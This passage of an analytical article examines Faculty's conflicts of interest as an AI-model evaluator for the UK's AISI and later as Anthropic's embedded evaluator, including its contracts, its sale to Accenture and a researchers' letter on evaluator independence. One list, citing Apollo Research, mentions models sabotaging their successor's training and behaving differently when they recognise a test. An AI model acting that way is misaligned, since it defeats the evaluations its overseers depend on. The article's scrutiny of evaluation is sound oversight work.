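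Natalie Bennett, a Green party member of the House of Lords, objected to one company taking many government AI contracts while helping AISI test language models. She compared it to a poacher turned gamekeeper, except that Faculty was "doing both roles at the same time". Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, asked how Faculty kept its advice to AISI unbiased and how it avoided exploiting what it learned there in the rest of its business.

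The government had answered the earlier criticism by pointing out that Faculty was "not conflicted through the development of their own model". That is correct, and it means Faculty has no model of its own to favour by marking down a competitor's. But as a reseller of OpenAI's models, Faculty has an incentive to test them leniently, because it has a worse product to offer its customers if a test shows that the latest one is unsafe. The government's reply does not address this incentive, and in January DSIT declined to comment further, saying it would not discuss individual commercial contracts.

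Faculty replied that "governments and model developers" trusted it because it had worked on AI safety for a decade, including against terrorism and child sexual abuse. This is a reasonable defence of its competence, but it is odd as a defence of its independence, because the critics were objecting to its business with both governments and developers.

Faculty could have made a better case. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with them, so a rule against all commercial ties would have left AISI with few experts to hire in 2023. A tester also depends on its reputation, and wrongly clearing one dangerous model could cost Faculty far more than a reseller's margin. Neither Bennett nor Sanchez-Graells alleged that Faculty had softened a result.

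The government has a similar conflict of interest. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it had recruited Anthropic to help transform public services the same week AISI changed its name. Ministers would be relying on a company whose models their own institute was examining. That does not excuse Faculty, but it means that replacing contractors with civil servants would not remove every conflict.

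Sanchez-Graells's second question, about what Faculty does with what it learns, is harder to answer. The Guardian article described the safeguards survey as a study of how people use language models for crime. The procurement notice describes more sensitive work, mapping the defences in selected commercial systems and the ways attackers might approach them. If those systems included products from OpenAI's competitors, Faculty was learning their weak points while selling OpenAI's models.

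DSIT listed no special terms in its order for the survey, although its standard conditions applied. The redacted December order added a term giving AISI ownership of any intellectual property Faculty developed. Faculty could reuse it only after telling AISI, which could refuse with reasonable justification. So officials had considered the problem by then, at least for that contract. The term covers methods and code, but it cannot cover what Faculty's staff remember when they return to advising customers on which model to buy.

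Faculty would not name the companies whose models it had tested. This was its most damaging refusal, because outsiders need those names to judge whether it had a conflict of interest. The article also does not make clear who commissioned the o1 test. If OpenAI paid for it, Faculty was testing a model for a company whose products it also sold to others.

### The drone work

Hadean's press release described joint work on "subject identification, tracking object movement" and on drones that operate in swarms. The Guardian understood that the work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting. Faculty did not answer when asked whether it was working on drones capable of lethal force. It declined to give more detail about its defence work, citing confidentiality agreements. It said it had "rigorous ethical policies" and followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI.

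Faculty's work on drones has little to do with whether it could judge a chatbot fairly, since a company that writes tracking software gains nothing obvious by passing or failing a language model. Bennett was partly concerned about influence on policy, because the government had not fully committed to a Lords committee's 2023 recommendation to keep a human in control of autonomous weapons. But AISI's contracts with Faculty were for research on models, and the published ones gave the company no say over weapons.

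The drone work is a bigger problem for Warner's green zone. Software that picks out and follows a person from the air is narrow AI, and its makers may understand it fully. The danger is in how its owner chooses to use it, which a test of whether people understand and control the system would not detect.

Faculty seemed unembarrassed by the publicity. Van der Lem, a Faculty executive, told Sifted in 2025 that many people who got in touch about the Guardian's story had "treated it as an advert". Van der Lem also argued that Britain and Europe needed sovereignty in defence.

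The Guardian disclosed in the article that its ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, invests in Mercuri VC, a fund with a minority stake in Faculty. The trust therefore stood to gain a little if Faculty prospered, so profit is an unlikely motive for the article's criticism of the company.

### How much public money Faculty received

The Guardian put Faculty's government contracts at "at least £26.6m", based on official disclosures. Another published total is about £45 million. Nobody can fully reconcile the two figures without the list of contracts behind each, but the notices show several ways that counts made in good faith could differ.

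The largest difference is between what a department awards and what it might eventually spend. Contracts Finder records £298,630 for the safeguards survey but also a range that runs up to £900,000. In September 2025 the Home Office awarded Faculty £600,000 for work on AI infrastructure. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025) also allows for about £3 million in the first year and mentions a £6 million total for optional extensions. Adding up the maximums therefore gives a much larger total than adding up the awards.

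Duplicate notices can also distort counts of Faculty's government contracts. The government published the first two AISI contracts on both of its procurement websites. It also published the safeguards survey notice twice, and BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) shows the second version with a ceiling of £600,000 instead of £900,000. For the year to spring 2025, BidStats' *Faculty* lists ten award notices for the company, with only seven different titles. Three of the ten also named other suppliers, so their full value may not have gone to Faculty.

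Some of the gap may be due to timing. The Guardian's total dates from January 2025, before the Home Office award and a £1.5 million contract that August for trial AI services to support the government's "reset" with the European Union (Contracts Finder, 2025). Totals that include value added tax can also be a fifth higher than those that exclude it.

The source of Faculty's government income matters more to the dispute over independence than the exact total. The three AISI contracts with published prices equal about 7% of even the lower figure. Faculty lost £4.4 million on sales of £32 million in the year to March 2024, so upsetting its other government customers would have been risky. Any financial pressure to tell ministers what they wanted to hear would have come mainly from its larger contracts with those customers, and a conflict check limited to AISI's own work would have missed it.

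## AGI forecasts, the sale to Accenture and evaluation inside Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

In November 2024, the month Faculty began its survey of safeguards for the government, Warner marked the company's tenth anniversary by telling organisations to stop waiting. He wrote in *Faculty at 10* (2024) that the biggest change in ten years was that Faculty used to say AI would be the most important technology of the time, and now said it already was. He had just visited San Francisco, where Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers, and he suggested that businesses fly their senior leaders out to ride in one. He wanted AI in schools, hospitals and police forces, funded by a more efficient economy.

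In the same article, Warner wrote that the world was "on the path towards the creation of true human level artificial intelligence" and that this would bring "both great opportunity and great danger". He asked for responsible stewardship but proposed no law or limit. His taxi story supports the case for adoption better than it supports the forecast, because a driverless taxi is a narrow system.

### AGI within five years

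In *The Geopolitics of AI*, from March 2025, Warner (2025) asked readers to take seriously the idea that AGI could arrive within five years, though he did not predict that it would. He wrote that nobody yet knew whether AGI was possible to build, but that he believed the field was getting closer. He considered forecasts of two to five years no longer outlandish, although there were "still sensible doubters". At Gresham in 2023 he had treated early arrival as one side of a grid and tried to be fair to the other side, but in 2025 he based his whole argument on it.

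Warner had been asked to speak about warfare at a security conference in St Moritz. He expected opponents to counter any short-term tactical gains from AI, so he thought its lasting effect would come from how it changed society. He compared AGI, which would automate cognitive labour, to the industrial revolution, which automated physical labour and let industrial nations dominate the others for centuries. He thought countries with AGI would have the same kind of advantage, and that a war between one of them and a country without it would be "entirely one-sided". He also expected personalised education, medical breakthroughs and great wealth.

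The comparison assumes that whoever builds AGI will control it. A steam engine had no goals, so the country that owned the engines benefited from them. But Warner wrote in the same article that no one knows how to build AGI that is guaranteed to be aligned, or how to stop its values from shifting later. If these problems remain unsolved, the first country to build AGI may not gain an advantage.

The comparison also gives every government a reason to hurry. Warner did not recommend a race, but he did not suggest how to avoid one. In 2023 he had at least described the pessimists' plan for a single international centre, which was meant to remove that pressure.

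### From "no guarantee" to "adopt widely"

Warner argued that nobody knows when AGI will come or whether it will be good, but that people should still try to push the future in a better direction. He saw Faculty's existing business as a way to do this, because he believed that "safely adopting AI will be a net positive in most possible futures". He expected safety to reduce accidents and misuse, and adoption to spread the economic benefit and stop power from becoming too centralised.

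His worry about alignment had not faded since 2023, but his remedy had changed. Neither article mentions limits on compute or a possible ban.

Warner's move from warning about AI to recommending its adoption makes more sense if the AI is narrow. A hospital that refuses a forecasting tool does nothing to slow an AI laboratory, and its patients lose the benefit. Such tools fall in the green zone of his Gresham lecture. By 2025, however, many organisations were renting general language models from the companies trying to build AGI, and their fees helped to pay for the next model. One hospital's subscription makes no difference to that funding, but Warner was recommending adoption to everyone.

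"Most possible futures" is also the wrong test. Suppose that wide adoption brings a gain of 1 in each of nine equally likely futures and a loss of 100 in a tenth. Adoption would be good in most futures but still a bad bet, with an average result of about minus 9. Warner described such a loss in 2023 when he warned about superweapons. To defend adoption, he would need to argue that it doesn't make the worst futures more likely, or that holding back would make them even more likely.

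Hardly anyone objects to adopting AI safely. But if nobody can guarantee that AGI is aligned, nobody can promise to adopt it safely, and the argument for safe adoption applies only to earlier systems.

His point about centralised power is weaker than his point about wealth. Ten thousand companies that rent the same model all depend on its owner, who can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. Wider use of AI doesn't spread control over it unless customers have several suppliers or can run models themselves.

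### The sale to Accenture

Six weeks later Warner discussed Britain's position on the Anglofuturism podcast, in the episode *Marc Warner on AI, State Capacity, and Britain's Technological Future* (2025). According to the episode's description, the subjects included aligning AI with human values and controlling frontier models as they become more powerful. They also included Britain's missed opportunities in cloud computing and foundation models (large general models that other products build on), and the bureaucracy that hinders innovation in government, including procurement rules that favour foreign technology giants over British companies.

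Accenture, which is incorporated in Ireland and listed in New York, announced on 6 January 2026 that it was buying Faculty and completed the purchase on 16 March. Accenture (2026) did not disclose the terms, but press reports put the price above $1 billion. More than 400 Faculty staff joined a group of about 784,000. Warner stayed on as Faculty's chief executive, became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its Global Management Committee.

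The sale fits the complaint about procurement, since a small British company that thinks the rules favour large companies has a reason to join one. But it also put Faculty, a supplier to the NHS and the Home Office, under foreign ownership, which fits less well with the case a Faculty executive had made the year before for British sovereignty in defence.

Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, said she wanted the group to lead in "the safe, widespread adoption of AI", which is close to Warner's wording in 2025. Warner said that the next few years would be "hugely consequential for the world" and that companies not built around AI would find it hard to adapt. He did not mention AGI or alignment, but this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because executives rarely express doubts in a takeover announcement.

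Sweet also said that Warner would help to shape Accenture's technology strategy, which he did from March 2026. Accenture was already one of Anthropic's most important customers. On 9 December 2025, four weeks before the Faculty announcement, the two companies had agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic said the companies would also jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design new products for clients.

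### Faculty inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow frontier model development and give independent evaluators more access, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026). Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's.

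Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists tasks familiar to Faculty: evaluating and red teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators also have new access, since they can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about building and deploying it, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic said this would let them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and find its blind spots. They could also report incidents and inform the public about benefits and risks.

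There are good reasons to want people inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of testing only the finished model:

- A model may do harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. It might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
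- A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

Apollo Research added that tests of the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the argument. The argument is still sound, because an outsider with a finished model cannot inspect a monitoring system that exists only inside the company.

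Access still has to produce something outsiders can use, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Without such standards, a dispute over whether to publish a serious finding would be settled by the contract.

In February 2024 Warner wanted AISI to write standards so that others could do the testing. Faculty now has testing work, but no one has agreed the standards. They would have set out what Faculty should look for and given the public a way to judge its work. Without them, Faculty and Anthropic, the company it is evaluating, are working out many of the details themselves.

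### The money

Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described the companies as "committing" the money, a stronger word than Anthropic used. The combined minimum of $2 billion is roughly four times the £360 million in government funding that the AI Security Institute had by May 2026.

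Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If only a quarter of Anthropic's minimum reached Faculty, that would be $50 million a year, more than Faculty's total sales in the year to March 2024. Accenture is far too big to depend on such a sum, but Reuters reported that its shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, so investors seem to have thought the partnership was worth a good deal.

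### The researchers' letter

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations on what would make embedded evaluation credible. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, whose research Warner had recommended at Gresham. They also include Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, so the demand for independence does not come only from people who fear extinction. The letter welcomes the companies' recent calls for embedded evaluators and does not name Accenture, but its five conditions can be used to assess the deal.

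| What the signatories ask for | What Anthropic and Accenture have |
|---|---|
| No ownership by the AI company, no other significant business with it and no pay that depends on findings | Accenture is a large Claude customer and develops products with Anthropic |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Accenture is the first, and Anthropic plans to work with others |
| Open methods and findings, and a direct line to the company's board | Evaluators can inform the public, but no reporting standard exists |
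| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic pays directly |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access "comparable to an employee's" |

The deal does worst on the first condition. The signatories allow an AI company to pay its evaluator but object to other significant business between the two, and the largest deployment of Claude Code seems significant. American law has a similar rule for auditors. A listed company pays its own auditor, but since 2002 the law has barred that auditor from selling it many kinds of consulting at the same time.

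Anthropic presented Accenture's commercial experience as a strength. *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice and would bring that knowledge to the tests. The argument has some merit, because a customer with tens of thousands of developers using Claude Code would suffer from a hidden fault and so has good reason to look for one.

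But Accenture has less reason to tell the public about faults. If Faculty finds one and Anthropic quietly repairs it, Accenture gets a better tool, whereas publishing it may make Accenture's clients hesitate to buy the products it builds on Claude. The conflict of interest therefore threatens publication more than detection, and there are no agreed rules for publication. This differs from the 2025 criticism that Faculty was reselling OpenAI's models while testing for the government, because AISI could at least decide for itself what to do with Faculty's results.

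Anthropic also conceded part of the objection, according to Stanciuc, saying that money from a pool or from government would be better but that neither source yet existed. Several AI companies would pay into a pool, so no single company could punish an evaluator by withdrawing its money. One company cannot create a pool alone, but it could pay an evaluator years in advance or give the money to a trustee who decides when to release it.

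Even if a government paid Faculty's entire fee, the other conflict would remain, because Accenture would still be selling its clients products built on Claude. Only a different evaluator or a much smaller commercial relationship would meet the letter's first condition. Anthropic's more useful answer is that the deal is not exclusive. Ya Libnan reported that both companies plan to work with other evaluators and developers in similar roles. A second team with the same access and no business with Anthropic could contradict Faculty if Faculty judged a model too leniently.

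### Who else could do it

Finding such a team is harder than the letter suggests. Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their use of outside evaluators that autumn, amid doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raised the same doubts about the letter's organisers. The Forum's twelve member organisations share board members and advisers, and many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Page Hedley, who signed the letter, heads an AI standards organisation and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

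In a December follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluation presented in the letter as an example. Bak-Coleman argued that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The paper also argued that the standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

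These criticisms of the Forum are fair, but they do not strengthen the case for Accenture. The hope of being invited back affects any evaluator that an AI company chooses, and Faculty's parent also does business with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the regulator, so a plant's owner cannot choose them or stop their pay. Neither Anthropic's arrangement nor the letter provides for that much independence.

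OpenAI, by contrast, signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the partners credible but said the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI therefore has more evaluators than Anthropic has announced, but they have less access than Anthropic has promised Faculty. Having more evaluators makes it harder for one lenient team to mislead the public, but they can't report on parts of the company they aren't shown.
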